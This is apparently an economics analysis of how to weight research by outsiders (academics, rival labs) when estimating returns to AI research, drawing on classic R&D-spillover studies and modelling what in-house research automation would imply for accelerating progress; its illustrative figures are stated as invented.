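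ln(80 / 30) / 5 ≈ 0.20 a year

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. For some groups, w may have risen, because Chinese laboratories now publish results from much larger training runs than academics can afford.

Secrecy between frontier companies matters most when the output is a single company's progress. Imagine three companies of equal size. If a researcher at a rival counts for half as much as one of the company's own, each company has an effective research input of 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2. If that weight falls to 0.1 over five years, the figure drops to 1.2, apart from any growth in staff. This reduces growth by:

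ln(2 / 1.2) / 5 ≈ 0.10 a year

With staff growing at 0.85 a year, effective input grows at only 0.75. For efficiency growth of 1.1, r is 1.5 instead of 1.3.

Calculating the progress of the whole frontier requires no weights between companies. But the companies now solve the same problems separately, and this duplication lowers λ in the Jones equation. Adjusting both λ and E for it would count the same loss twice.

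### Ideas that travel without papers

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and frontier companies will pay a great deal to hire them. In August 2025, Fortune reported Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic's staff were refusing $100 million offers from Mark Zuckerberg. Such sums pay for talent as well as knowledge, so they don't show how much a rival's secrets are worth.

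RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear outside safety evaluators could pass their technology to competitors. One measure under consideration would stop evaluators from working for several rival laboratories at once.

Staff move in both directions. Epoch AI gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for Mistral, but notes that many others go from universities to companies with more compute. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where researchers worried about talent concentrating in a few closed laboratories. AI companies now attract academics from other fields too. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists and philosophers who recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including Charles Jones, who proposed the equation behind these estimates of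 r.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. As a result, American companies probably gain fewer ideas from abroad through hiring.

These moves can make research input seem to grow when it hasn't. Suppose there are 1,000 insiders, and outsiders together contribute as much as another 1,000 insiders. A frontier company then hires 100 academics who were each already contributing as much as an insider. The narrow count rises by 10%. If the academics are no more productive in their new jobs, total research input is still equivalent to 2,000 insiders. An analyst who uses the narrow count will overestimate input growth and underestimate r.

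Ideas also spread through gossip and leaks. Many American laboratories are close together in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Epoch AI thinks helps them learn from each other. In spring 2026 someone leaked the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to thezvi's *AI #162*. That code shows how the tool uses a model, which is less valuable to a rival than knowing how Anthropic trains one.

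### How long do reproductions take?

Sometimes companies only need to know that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one company succeeds, others know that the effort is worthwhile and which general direction to take.

The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or the training method. DeepMind published these details the same day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

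Other companies copied OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its actual lead was longer.

Some of the followers used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Getting a method to work is also quicker than matching the original model with it. Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months before an open model matched o1-preview.

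Both cases are biased towards fast reproduction, because AlphaFold 2 and o1 could do things that no earlier system could, so everyone knew there was something to copy. If a company finds an optimiser that cuts its training compute by 20%, outsiders may notice only that its next model is a little better or cheaper. They can't tell whether the cause was the optimiser, better data or more chips. Many efficiency gains are like this, and may stay secret for much longer than seven months.

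Open models have stayed about the same distance behind the frontier, which suggests that secrecy has not had a large effect, since the gap would probably widen if followers could no longer learn from the leaders. But distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, doesn't require knowing the leaders' methods, so it could keep the gap steady even as fewer ideas spread.

### What a falling weight does to r

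The outsiders' effective contribution, w · O, grows at the sum of the growth rates of w and O. If the weight falls at 0.20 a year and the number of outsiders grows at 0.15, then:

growth of w · O = −0.20 + 0.15 = −0.05

So the outsiders' contribution shrinks by about 5% a year, even though more of them are working. Suppose insiders and outsiders each supply half of the effective research, and insiders grow at 0.85. Weighting the growth rates by these shares gives:

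g_E = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.40

r = 1.1 / 0.40 = 2.75

With a constant weight, input growth was 0.50 and r was 2.2. Accounting for secrecy raises r because research input grows more slowly while efficiency growth stays the same.

A fall of 0.20 a year leaves the weight at 37% of its original value after five years. If the weight fell at 0.05 a year, r would be 2.3, compared with 4.4 at 0.50 a year.

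The outsiders' share of research matters just as much. Insiders have 22% of the credit on Barnett's list of innovations, which puts r at 3.6 with a constant weight and would put it at 7.3 with a weight that falls at 0.20 a year. On the list by Cottier and colleagues, where insiders have 81%, the same change would raise r only from 1.5 to 1.6.

The effect also fades over time. The table continues the example with equal shares at the start:

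| Years from start | Growth, constant weight | r | Growth, falling weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 0.84 | 1.3 |

By the second year, growth is slightly faster with the falling weight, because the outsiders' share shrinks sooner and the fast-growing insiders make up more of the total. Averaged over all five years, r is about 1.5 in both cases. An analyst with a long series and rapidly growing insiders therefore doesn't need to know precisely how fast w falls. The rate matters more in an estimate for a short period in which outsiders still did much of the effective research.

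The weight need not fall for every group. Suppose academics and Chinese laboratories each supply a quarter of effective research at the start. The academics' contribution shrinks at 0.05 a year as above, but the Chinese laboratories keep a constant weight and grow at 0.5, an invented figure. Then:

g_E = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.25 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.54

r = 1.1 / 0.54 ≈ 2.0

This is lower than the 2.2 that came from a constant weight for all outsiders. Continued openness in China could therefore more than cancel the effect of growing secrecy elsewhere.

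### A false break in 2020

A simpler way to account for secrecy is to count researchers broadly up to 2020 and narrowly afterwards, but the switch creates a break in the series that doesn't reflect any change in research.

Take the same example and let it start in 2020, with 1,000 insiders and outsiders worth another 1,000. The broad count for 2020 is 2,000. A year later there are about 2,340 insiders, and with the falling weight, outsiders are worth about 950. Research input has grown from 2,000 to 3,290, or 0.50 in log units. But the analyst now counts only the 2,340 insiders:

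measured growth = ln(2,340 / 2,000) ≈ 0.16

r = 1.1 / 0.16 ≈ 7

The correct figure for that year is about 2.2. The analyst has in effect assumed that outsiders worth 1,000 insiders stopped contributing overnight.

Calculating growth separately for the two periods avoids the sudden drop, but measured growth then jumps from 0.50 to 0.85 in 2020, and r falls from 2.2 to 1.3. A reader might conclude that ideas had suddenly become much harder to find, when only the definition had changed.

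The disclosure record doesn't support a break in 2020 either. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail that year, and the main restrictions at OpenAI and Google date from 2023 and 2025. Outsiders also kept producing methods that large developers adopted, including Muon in late 2024. An analyst who prefers the narrow definition can apply it to every year, which at least keeps the series consistent.

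## How do economists count research done elsewhere?

Economists who study research spending usually count a firm's own research in full and discount other organisations' research according to how similar it is to the firm's own. Studies of American companies find that firms gain a great deal from each other's research. There are too few frontier AI companies for the same statistical analysis to work well, but this way of counting splits the weight given to outside research into how relevant that research is and how much effect it has, which are easier to study separately.

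### From yearly research to a stock

Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, set out the framework on which later studies build. It starts from a research stock, which adds up a firm's past research and discounts older work as it goes out of date. In its simplest form:

K(this year) = R(this year) + (1 − δ) · K(last year)

K is the stock, R is the research done in a year, and δ (delta) is the fraction of old knowledge that loses its value each year. Economists often set δ at 15%. Suppose a new company does 1,000 researcher-years of work in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third. Its stock is 1,000 after one year, 2,850 after two (2,000 plus 85% of 1,000) and about 6,420 after three.

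Griliches used a more general form with a separate weight for each past year, because projects take time to finish and firms take more time to use the results. He expected a firm's research to pay off most after three to five years and to keep little private value after ten. He thought public research takes longer to have an effect and goes out of date more slowly.

The right depreciation rate, δ, depends on whose benefit the analyst is measuring. When a firm's knowledge leaks to its rivals, the firm loses its advantage, but the knowledge is as useful as before. Griliches therefore expected knowledge to lose value more slowly for society than for the firm that produced it. An estimate of progress across the whole AI frontier should use the lower rate for society, because it doesn't matter which company holds a method.

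Using stocks instead of yearly research gives outsiders more influence. A group that has grown slowly has a lot of past work relative to its current work, while most of a fast-growing company's research is recent. If yearly research has long grown by a constant factor G, then:

K = R · G / (G − 1 + δ)

Take the earlier example of 1,000 insiders growing at 0.85 a year in log units, 100,000 outsiders growing at 0.15, and a spillover weight of 0.01. On yearly research, the two groups contribute equally. On stocks they don't:

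| Knowledge lost each year, δ | Insiders' stock | Outsiders' weighted stock | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (yearly research only) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1,270 | 1,760 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 1,570 | 3,730 | 3.1 |

The last column uses efficiency growth of 1.1, as before. Nobody knows the right δ for AI. Some parts of today's models date from 2015 or earlier, while DeepSeek replaced its own attention design within a couple of years.

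### Measuring closeness

The next step is to add up everyone else's stocks:

S = c₁ · K₁ + c₂ · K₂ + c₃ · K₃ + …

S is the outside research available to a firm, and each c is a weight for how relevant one outside organisation's work is to that firm. Griliches concluded that he could not estimate every c from the data, because with about 20 years of figures for about 20 industries, each industry's equation would have too many unknowns. So he proposed setting the weights in advance from a measure of "technological distance", such as how often patents in one field cite patents in another.

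He also warned against using purchases to measure how much one industry borrows from another's research. A firm that buys a better computer for the old price benefits from the computer maker's research without borrowing any of its ideas. Makers of photographic equipment and of scientific instruments may buy little from each other and still learn a lot from each other's research. In AI, weights based on purchases would make Nvidia the most important outsider and give no weight to an academic who publishes for free.

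Adam Jaffe supplied a practical measure in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D* (1986). He described each firm by the fractions of its patents that fall into different technical fields, and compared two firms' profiles with a formula known as the cosine:

closeness = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) · √(y₁² + y₂² + …))

Here x₁ is the share of the first firm's patents that are in field 1, y₁ is the second firm's share in the same field, and so on. Closeness is 1 for firms with identical shares and 0 for firms with no field in common. If one firm divides its patents equally between batteries and motors, and another between batteries and glass, their closeness is 0.5.

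The cosine treats every pair of fields as either identical or unrelated, so a firm that patents computer screens and one that patents computer processors would have a closeness of 0. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) added a measure that treats two fields as close if the same firms often patent in both.

### Estimating the effect

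Closeness says whose research is relevant, but not how much it helps. To find that out, economists compare many firms over many years and fit an equation such as:

ln(output) = γ · ln(K) + μ · ln(S) + other influences

γ (gamma) is the effect of the firm's own research and μ (mu) is the effect of everyone else's. If μ is 0.2, doubling the outside stock raises output by about 15%. The other influences include the firm's staff and equipment, a constant for each firm, and a constant for each year, to absorb events that affect everyone.

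Griliches used a simple version of this model to show that returns to research look larger for an industry than for a firm. Suppose γ is 0.10 and μ is 0.05. If one small firm raises its research stock by 10%, its output rises by about 1.0%. If all firms do so, output rises by about 1.4%, because each firm also gains from the others' research and the combined effect is γ + μ. Studies of single firms and of the whole industry can therefore produce different estimates that are both correct.

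Jaffe estimated that if every firm increased its research by 10%, patents would rise by 20%, with more than half of the increase coming from spillovers. But a rival's research can take away a firm's customers as well as teach it something, and he also found that firms doing little research of their own had lower profits when similar firms did a lot.

### Knowledge gained and business lost

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen measured closeness between firms in two ways to separate the effects of learning from those of lost business. They compared firms' patents to find out who could learn from whom, and firms' sales by industry to find out who competed with whom. The two measures differ because some firms use similar technology but sell to different customers, while others compete for the same customers with different technology. If a firm does better when firms with similar technology do more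 research, it is probably learning from them. If its market value falls when its competitors do more research, it is probably losing business to them.

Bloom and colleagues used data on 705 publicly listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001. They found that firms gained knowledge from other firms' research and lost business when competitors did research, but the gains were much larger. They estimate that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

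Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They put the return on an extra dollar of research at 58% for society and 14% for the firm, but caution that this calculation is rough. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise between 1995 and 2004. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of 32 papers, also finds that social returns far exceed private ones, mainly because of spillovers.

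These figures don't directly give a spillover weight. The social return is four times the private one, but this doesn't show that outside research matters more to a firm than its own, because the extra 44 percentage points are spread over all the other firms. Divided equally among 1,984 of them, the gain is about 0.02 points each, compared with 14 for the firm that did the research, which implies a weight of less than 0.002. This estimate is crude, since close neighbours gain far more than the average firm and part of the private return is business taken from competitors. Still, large total spillovers are compatible with a very small weight for each recipient.

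The gains also depend on who does the research and who uses it. Bloom and colleagues find that smaller firms' research benefits others less, because these firms more often work in technical niches. Dyevre (2023) finds that smaller firms gain more than large ones from public research. If that also holds in AI, academic research may help companies behind the frontier more than the leaders, and so contribute more to catch-up progress than to frontier progress.

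### Absorbing outside research

A firm has to know a good deal already to make use of other people's research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity and argued that firms build it largely by doing research themselves. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they modelled a firm's useful knowledge roughly as:

useful knowledge = own research + a · (leaked research + public research)

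a is the fraction of outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, and it rises with the firm's own research. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of research, 10,000 units are available outside, and a is 0.02. The company has 1,200 useful units. If it doubles its own research and a rises to 0.03, it has 2,300.

Without the rise in a, the company would have 2,200. The extra 100 came from outside research, even though that research didn't change. An analyst who holds the spillover weight constant would credit that 100 to the company's own staff.

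This fits the case of Muon, which Nvidia could use at scale only after its engineers found a new way to divide the work among chips. It also means w can rise as frontier companies hire more researchers, even while secrecy lowers it. The two effects could roughly cancel, but no one has measured either.

Organisations differ in absorptive capacity, which is their ability to use outside research. This is a reason to treat the usefulness of research as depending on both the organisation that produces it and the one that uses it. The same paper may be very useful to a company that can test it on thousands of chips and almost useless to one that can't.

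### How long do ideas take to leak?

Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly their rivals found out about their work. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They usually knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

Public research seems to take much longer to raise productivity. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy describes work by Fieldhouse and Mertens on the United States from 1947 to 2019. A 1% increase in the federal government's research stock was typically followed 8 to 15 years later by a 0.2% increase in national productivity. Dyevre, who matched agencies to firms by comparing their patents, found an effect on firms after five years.

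AI ideas often spread faster than this. Other companies reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and large developers were using Muon the year after its release. But a company can know a method without benefiting from it, so these cases are more comparable to Mansfield's figures than to the productivity studies.

The analyst includes a lag by using outsiders' stocks from an earlier year. As with DeepMind's embargo, a constant lag doesn't change growth rates, but it reduces the contributions of fast-growing groups the most. With a lag of one year, a group growing at 0.85 loses 57% of its current contribution, while one growing at 0.15 loses 14%. Using the same lag for all outsiders is convenient but probably wrong, because a rival's secret may take a year to leak, while a published paper is available the same day.

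### Narrow and broad research on crops

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) uses two measures of research on crop yields instead of weights. The narrow measure covers work to make seeds more productive through breeding and genetic engineering. The broad measure adds research on protecting crops, for example with herbicides and pesticides. Either measure is defensible, because both kinds of research can raise the harvest from a field.

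For corn, narrow research rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while broad research rose about fivefold. Both calculations use the same yields, so the broad measure gives an r nearly twice as high (ln 23 divided by ln 5). But research productivity fell steeply on both measures, so the choice of measure did not affect the paper's main conclusion.

Reporting both results is an honest way to handle an uncertain boundary and requires no estimate of w. It works well when both extremes lead to the same conclusion. For AI, the two extremes can put r on opposite sides of 1, so an analyst needs some idea of where the truth lies between them.

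### Do random weights work just as well?

In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman weighted foreign research by how much each country imported from the country that did it. They found that foreign research raised productivity, and more so in countries more open to trade.

Wolfgang Keller repeated the analysis with random weights in place of the trade figures. In *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (1998), he reported spillovers about as large as those found with the trade figures, and the random weights often explained productivity as well or better. If random weights do as well as trade figures, the results can't show that ideas travel through trade.

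Coe and Alexander Hoffmaister replied in 1999 that Keller's weights were too close to equal, on average, to count as random in the relevant sense. Each country's foreign research stock was therefore close to a simple average of every other country's stock. When they used weights that varied more, the estimated spillovers disappeared. This supports the finding that foreign research matters, but an equal-weighted average still performs about as well as a trade-weighted one.

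The weights are hard to estimate because research stocks tend to grow together. Suppose one outside group grows at 0.50 a year and another at 0.55. Their combined growth is between 0.50 and 0.55 whether an analyst gives the first group 90% of the weight or 10%. The data can hardly distinguish the two choices, but for the same reason the choice makes little difference to r.

AI differs in this respect. Papers at language conferences grew at 0.22 a year and OpenAI's staff at 0.85, so moving weight from academics to other companies changes measured research input a lot. This large difference should in principle also make it easier to test the weights against data, but the record of AI efficiency is short and imprecise.

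### Learning from each other or responding to the same opportunity

Similar firms may also do well at the same time for reasons unrelated to spillovers. If a new kind of chip makes larger models practical, every AI company may expand its research and improve its models. Each company's progress would then rise with its neighbours' research, even if none of them had learned from the others. Griliches emphasises such statistical difficulties in his 1991 survey, *The Search for R&D Spillovers*.

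Bloom and colleagues' answer is to look at changes in research that come from tax rules. American states and the federal government give tax credits for research, and the credits vary by state and year. A dollar of research costs a firm, relative to having no credit:

relative cost = (1 − credits − tax rate) / (1 − tax rate)

With a tax rate of 30% and credits of 10%, the relative cost of research is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86 cents per dollar. Lucking and colleagues explain that the location of a firm's inventors shows which states' rules apply to it. If a state raises its credit, firms with laboratories there do more research for a reason unrelated to new technical opportunities. If similar firms in other states then become more productive, spillovers are the likely cause. The test would fail if states raised their credits because they expected a technological boom, but it is much better than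 a plain correlation.

Clancy explains that Fieldhouse and Mertens read the historical records behind 218 large changes in federal research budgets and set aside those that responded to the economy. The results were about the same with all the changes included. One remaining worry is that governments spend more when they expect research to succeed. For example, the launch of Sputnik showed American officials both that they were behind in space and that spaceflight was possible.

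Tax credits would be less useful for frontier AI, because many of the American companies are in the San Francisco Bay Area and face the same state tax rules. American export controls on chips might work better, because they reduced Chinese laboratories' access to compute for largely political reasons. Economists could check whether Western developers then made slower progress in the areas where those laboratories had been strongest. The result would still be hard to interpret, since a shortage of chips may lead a laboratory to do more research on efficiency.

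### Three AI profiles

To apply the closeness measure to AI, suppose organisations divide their research among pre-training, post-training and systems (software that runs models faster on many chips). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Systems | Closeness to the frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Follower | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
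| Academic group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

For the academic group, the top of the formula is:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.20

The two profiles have lengths of √0.42 (0.65) and √0.54 (0.73). Dividing 0.20 by the product of these lengths gives 0.42. For the follower, the numerator is 0.38 and the lengths are 0.65 and 0.60, which gives 0.98.

Closeness is only part of the spillover weight. An extra unit of the company's own research raises its stock by a fraction 1/K, and so raises output by γ/K. An extra unit of research in an outside group with closeness c raises the outside stock by c/S, and output by μ · c/S. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the weight:

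w = (μ / γ) · (K / S) · c

Suppose the company has a stock of 10,000 researcher-years, followers have 5,000 and academics have 50,000. Then S is 0.98 × 5,000 + 0.42 × 50,000, or 25,900. If μ is half of γ, w is about 0.19 for followers and 0.08 for academics. Without an estimate of μ/γ, closeness shows only that a researcher-year at a follower counts 2.3 times as much as an academic one.

Even the ratio depends on how closely related the three fields are assumed to be. Faster systems make models cheaper to train, so systems research has some relevance to a company that mostly does pre-training. If every pair of different fields counts as half related, and identical profiles still have a closeness of 1, the academic group's closeness rises from 0.42 to 0.81, while the follower's barely changes.

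Counting only research that affects the measured output changes the ratio in the other direction. An analyst whose efficiency measure is based on training compute should leave out systems research, since most of it saves time rather than calculations. That leaves 30% of the academic group's work, with a closeness of 0.91, for a product of 0.27. The follower keeps 80% of its work, with a closeness of 0.99, for a product of 0.80, so its researcher-years count about three times as much as the academics'.

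A more serious problem is that high closeness can indicate duplication. The follower is close to the frontier company partly because it works on the same problems, many of which the frontier company may have solved several months earlier. Patents limit this problem in the economists' data because an invention must be new to be patented, but no comparable test filters the work of an AI laboratory. A closeness of 0.98 means that the follower's discoveries would be relevant to the frontier company if it hadn't already made them.

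### Adding or multiplying

The economists' equation also treats outsiders differently from the additive formula for research input used so far, E = I + w · O. In logarithms, effects add up, which means that the underlying stocks multiply. If μ is half of γ, research input is:

E = K^(2/3) · S^(1/3)

Effective research grows at two thirds of the insiders' growth rate plus one third of the outsiders'. With rates of 0.85 and 0.15, it grows at 0.62 a year, and r stays at 1.8 as long as the growth rates hold. In the additive example, r fell from 2.2 to 1.3 in five years because insiders came to do nearly all the effective research.

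The two forms rest on different views of what outsiders contribute. If frontier staff can do anything academics do, adding makes sense, and academics matter less as the companies grow. If academics supply something the companies can't easily produce themselves, such as unusual ideas, multiplying is more accurate. But strict multiplication would mean a frontier company could make no progress without outside research, which is hard to believe. The truth is probably in between, and published estimates of r for AI provide little evidence about where.

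### Which data could an analyst use?

An estimate for AI would need information about each organisation's research and about how ideas pass between them. Some of it exists:

| What the analyst needs | Possible source | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Papers by topic, job advertisements, lists of contributors in technical reports | Companies publish a selection of their work |
| Lags | Time from a method's release to its first documented use | Frontier companies seldom document use |
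| Closeness | Profiles, citations in technical reports, researchers' job moves | A citation may be a courtesy, and a secret borrowing leaves none |
| Effect on output | Each company's efficiency over time | No company regularly publishes it |

Patents are the standard source for profiles in other industries, but they are less useful here. A patent makes an invention public, so a company that wants to keep a training method secret has a reason not to patent it.

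Other measures of closeness might complement the profiles. Lucking and colleagues mention that Lychagin and others found that geographical distance matters separately, and that Colino used patent citations to trace how past research leads to later spillovers. For AI, job moves may be the best equivalent, since researchers who change jobs can bring ideas that never appear in a paper.

### Too few companies

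Even with better data, there would be only a handful of frontier companies to study. Suppose five companies reported their efficiency every year for five years, which is far more than they do now. That would give 25 observations, whereas Bloom and colleagues had data on 705 firms over about two decades. The equation has 11 unknowns: a constant for each company, a constant for each year after the first, and the effects of a company's own research and of outside research. Estimating them would leave only 14 observations' worth of information to deal with errors in the data.

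The five companies are also too similar to reveal the effect of academic research. If all of them are about equally close to academia, they have the same academic research to draw on in any given year. The constants for each year would then absorb its effect, along with the effects of better chips and everything else that changed for all five. Griliches pointed out that comparing firms within one industry can't reveal the effect of a pool of knowledge they all share.

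One way round this is to include the dozens of smaller developers. The companies would then differ more in their profiles and resources, but the result would mostly describe how followers learn. Another way is to compare areas of AI, such as language, vision and speech, as economists compare industries. That would provide more variation, but it would average over many companies that never come near the frontier.

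Analysts can also start from a plausible range for the weight and use the data to narrow it, as Erdil and colleagues did for r. But with so little data, the estimate would stay close to the starting range.

Case studies of single methods avoid the statistics. A study of Muon, for example, could estimate when each developer adopted it and how much compute it saved them. Griliches thought such studies were valuable but expensive, and open to the objection that researchers choose famous successes, and Muon is now one of them.

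### Has anyone tried this for AI?

The main estimates of r for AI software do not use a spillover-weighted stock, but Erdil and colleagues note that a measure of research input can miss spillovers from neighbouring fields. The inventories of innovations by Cottier and colleagues and by Barnett come closer because their shares of credit can be turned into weights, though neither was designed for that.

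A reasonable start would be to combine the two approaches, taking a rough average weight for all outsiders from the inventories and adjusting it for each group's closeness. Suppose the average is 0.01 for 5,000 researchers at followers and 95,000 academics, and a researcher at a follower counts 2.3 times as much as an academic. The weights are then about 0.022 for followers and 0.009 for academics. These are much lower than the 0.19 and 0.08 in the earlier example, which depended on a guess about μ/γ. Until someone measures that ratio for AI, the level of the weights has to come from the inventories or from judgement.

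## What does the definition imply for a company that automates its own research?

A broad definition of research input raises r, but that doesn't make runaway progress more likely at a company that automates only its own research. Under this definition, a high r means efficiency rises a lot when all the contributing research doubles, including work at universities and rival laboratories. A company's automated researchers multiply only the company's own work.

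Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that an r above 1 leads to runaway progress. This inference holds when automation multiplies the same inputs that the analyst counted, but if the analyst counted broadly, automation multiplies only some of them.

### One company's research grows tenfold

Suppose insiders supply half of the effective research, and automation raises their contribution tenfold while outsiders' contribution stays the same. The effect on total research input depends on how easily inside research can replace outside research. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

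E = (s · I^ρ + (1 − s) · O^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I and O are inside and outside research relative to their starting levels, so both begin at 1, and s is the insiders' share at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable and simply add up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the multiplying form, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which E = I^s · O^(1−s). If ρ is −1, they are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Tenfold growth inside then gives:

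Interchangeable: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Cobb-Douglas: 10^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 3.2

Strong complements: 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.8

With strong complements, even a millionfold increase inside the company would not quite double the total.

A jump of this kind speeds up progress, but runaway progress requires the speed to keep rising afterwards. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction in a simple mathematical model, in which higher baseline research productivity can accelerate progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying.

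### The inside share

The Cobb-Douglas case is the easiest to work out. The company runs its automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so I = c · A, and outside research stays at a fixed level O. Putting both into the Jones equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · [(c · A)^s · O^(1−s)]^λ

Collecting the powers of A:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(s·λ − β)

Progress accelerates if s · λ is larger than β, where s is the inside share. This means that the usual threshold of 1 applies to s · r rather than to r alone.

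Under the broad definition, r is g_A divided by s · g_I + (1 − s) · g_O. Multiplying by s gives:

s · r = g_A / (g_I + ((1 − s)/s) · g_O)

The narrow estimate is g_A / g_I. The formula for s · r differs only by an extra term in the denominator, which is positive while outside research is growing, so s · r can't exceed the narrow estimate. For example, if inside growth is 0.85, outside growth is 0.15 and efficiency growth is 1.1, an equal split gives a broad r of 2.2 and an s · r of 1.1, while the narrow estimate is 1.3.

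The table repeats the calculation for other inside shares, including those from the two inventories of innovations.

| Insiders' share, s | Broad r | s · r |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (narrow definition) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 81% (list by Cottier and colleagues) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 22% (Barnett's list) | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The more credit outsiders get, the higher r is and the weaker the company's own loop is. At these growth rates, the loop fades if insiders supply less than about 38% of the effective research. An analyst who read only the middle column would conclude that giving outsiders more credit makes the loop stronger.

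The exception is when outsiders' effective contribution is shrinking, for instance because secrecy makes their work less useful. If it shrinks at 0.05 a year, as in the earlier example, s · r is about 1.4, slightly above the narrow estimate.

### If the company can replace outsiders

When inside and outside research are interchangeable, a similar test applies at any given moment. A 1% gain in efficiency raises inside research by 1%, and total input by 1% times the insiders' current share. But that share now rises as inside research grows, from 50% in the example to 10/11, or 91%, after the tenfold jump.

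| Relationship | Total input after the jump | Insiders' share after the jump | Share × r of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 5.5 times | 91% | 2.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 times | 50% | 1.1 |
| Strong complements | 1.8 times | 9% | 0.2 |

The share in the table is the percentage by which total input rises when inside research rises by 1%. If inside and outside research are strong complements, the share falls sharply, because the unchanged outside research limits total input. If they are interchangeable, the share approaches 100% and the full broad r of 2.2 applies. In that case the usual inference is right, and the narrow estimate of 1.3 understates how strong the loop would become.

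Outsiders can still delay acceleration in this case. On Barnett's list, insiders start with a 22% share, and that share times r is 0.8, so the first gains from automation would fade. But once inside research had grown by about 35%, the product would pass 1. A company that hires quickly or buys more chips could achieve that growth without help from AI.

Even if the inputs are interchangeable, the broad definition may add less to the forecast than it first seems to, because the same example gave an r of only 1.5 when averaged over five years.

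### Which case fits AI?

Nobody has estimated how easily a frontier company's research can replace outside research, but indirect evidence suggests that much of what outsiders contribute is replaceable. Muon, for example, is close to an older optimiser, and a company with thousands of automated researchers could presumably search for such methods itself. Those researchers could also read everything outsiders have already published, including ideas no company has had time to test.

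Past growth rates suggest that insiders and outsiders are not strong complements. If they were, and insiders grew at 0.85 a year and outsiders at 0.15 from equal starting shares, the growth of total research input would have fallen from 0.50 to about 0.17 within five years. Efficiency gains should then have slowed markedly. Recent estimates of those gains are higher than older ones, but they use different methods, so this is only weak evidence.

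Other outside contributions are harder to replace. Specialist suppliers collect data from doctors, lawyers and engineers, which a company can't produce by running more copies of its model. Copies of one model may also share blind spots that a varied group of academics wouldn't have. Research on training methods seems close to the interchangeable case, and frontier research as a whole seems to fall somewhere between that and Cobb-Douglas. The company's loop would then be stronger than s · r but would take time to reach the full r.

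### Is one company too small to matter?

One objection to forecasts of runaway progress is that any single company employs only a small part of the relevant labour pool. Ideas spread, so the whole field produces algorithmic progress together. The field's workforce has multiplied without an obvious change in the rate of progress, so a fivefold rise in one company's effective staff might bring a one-time gain of about a year of algorithmic progress. To gain more, the company would have to match the rest of the world's research and then keep growing as fast as the world's workforce used to.

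The effect of automating a company's own research depends on the spillover weight, which is how much an outside researcher counts relative to an insider. With 1,000 insiders, 100,000 outsiders and a weight of 1, a tenfold increase in the insiders' input raises total input by only 9%. With a weight of 0.01, the same increase multiplies total input by 5.5.

Eth and Davidson give a reason to prefer the low weight. They argue that most of the world's AI researchers neither work on the most capable systems nor come close to the limits of human ability. By contrast, they say, a company could use the chips that trained a frontier model to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years millions, and could direct a large share of them at frontier research.

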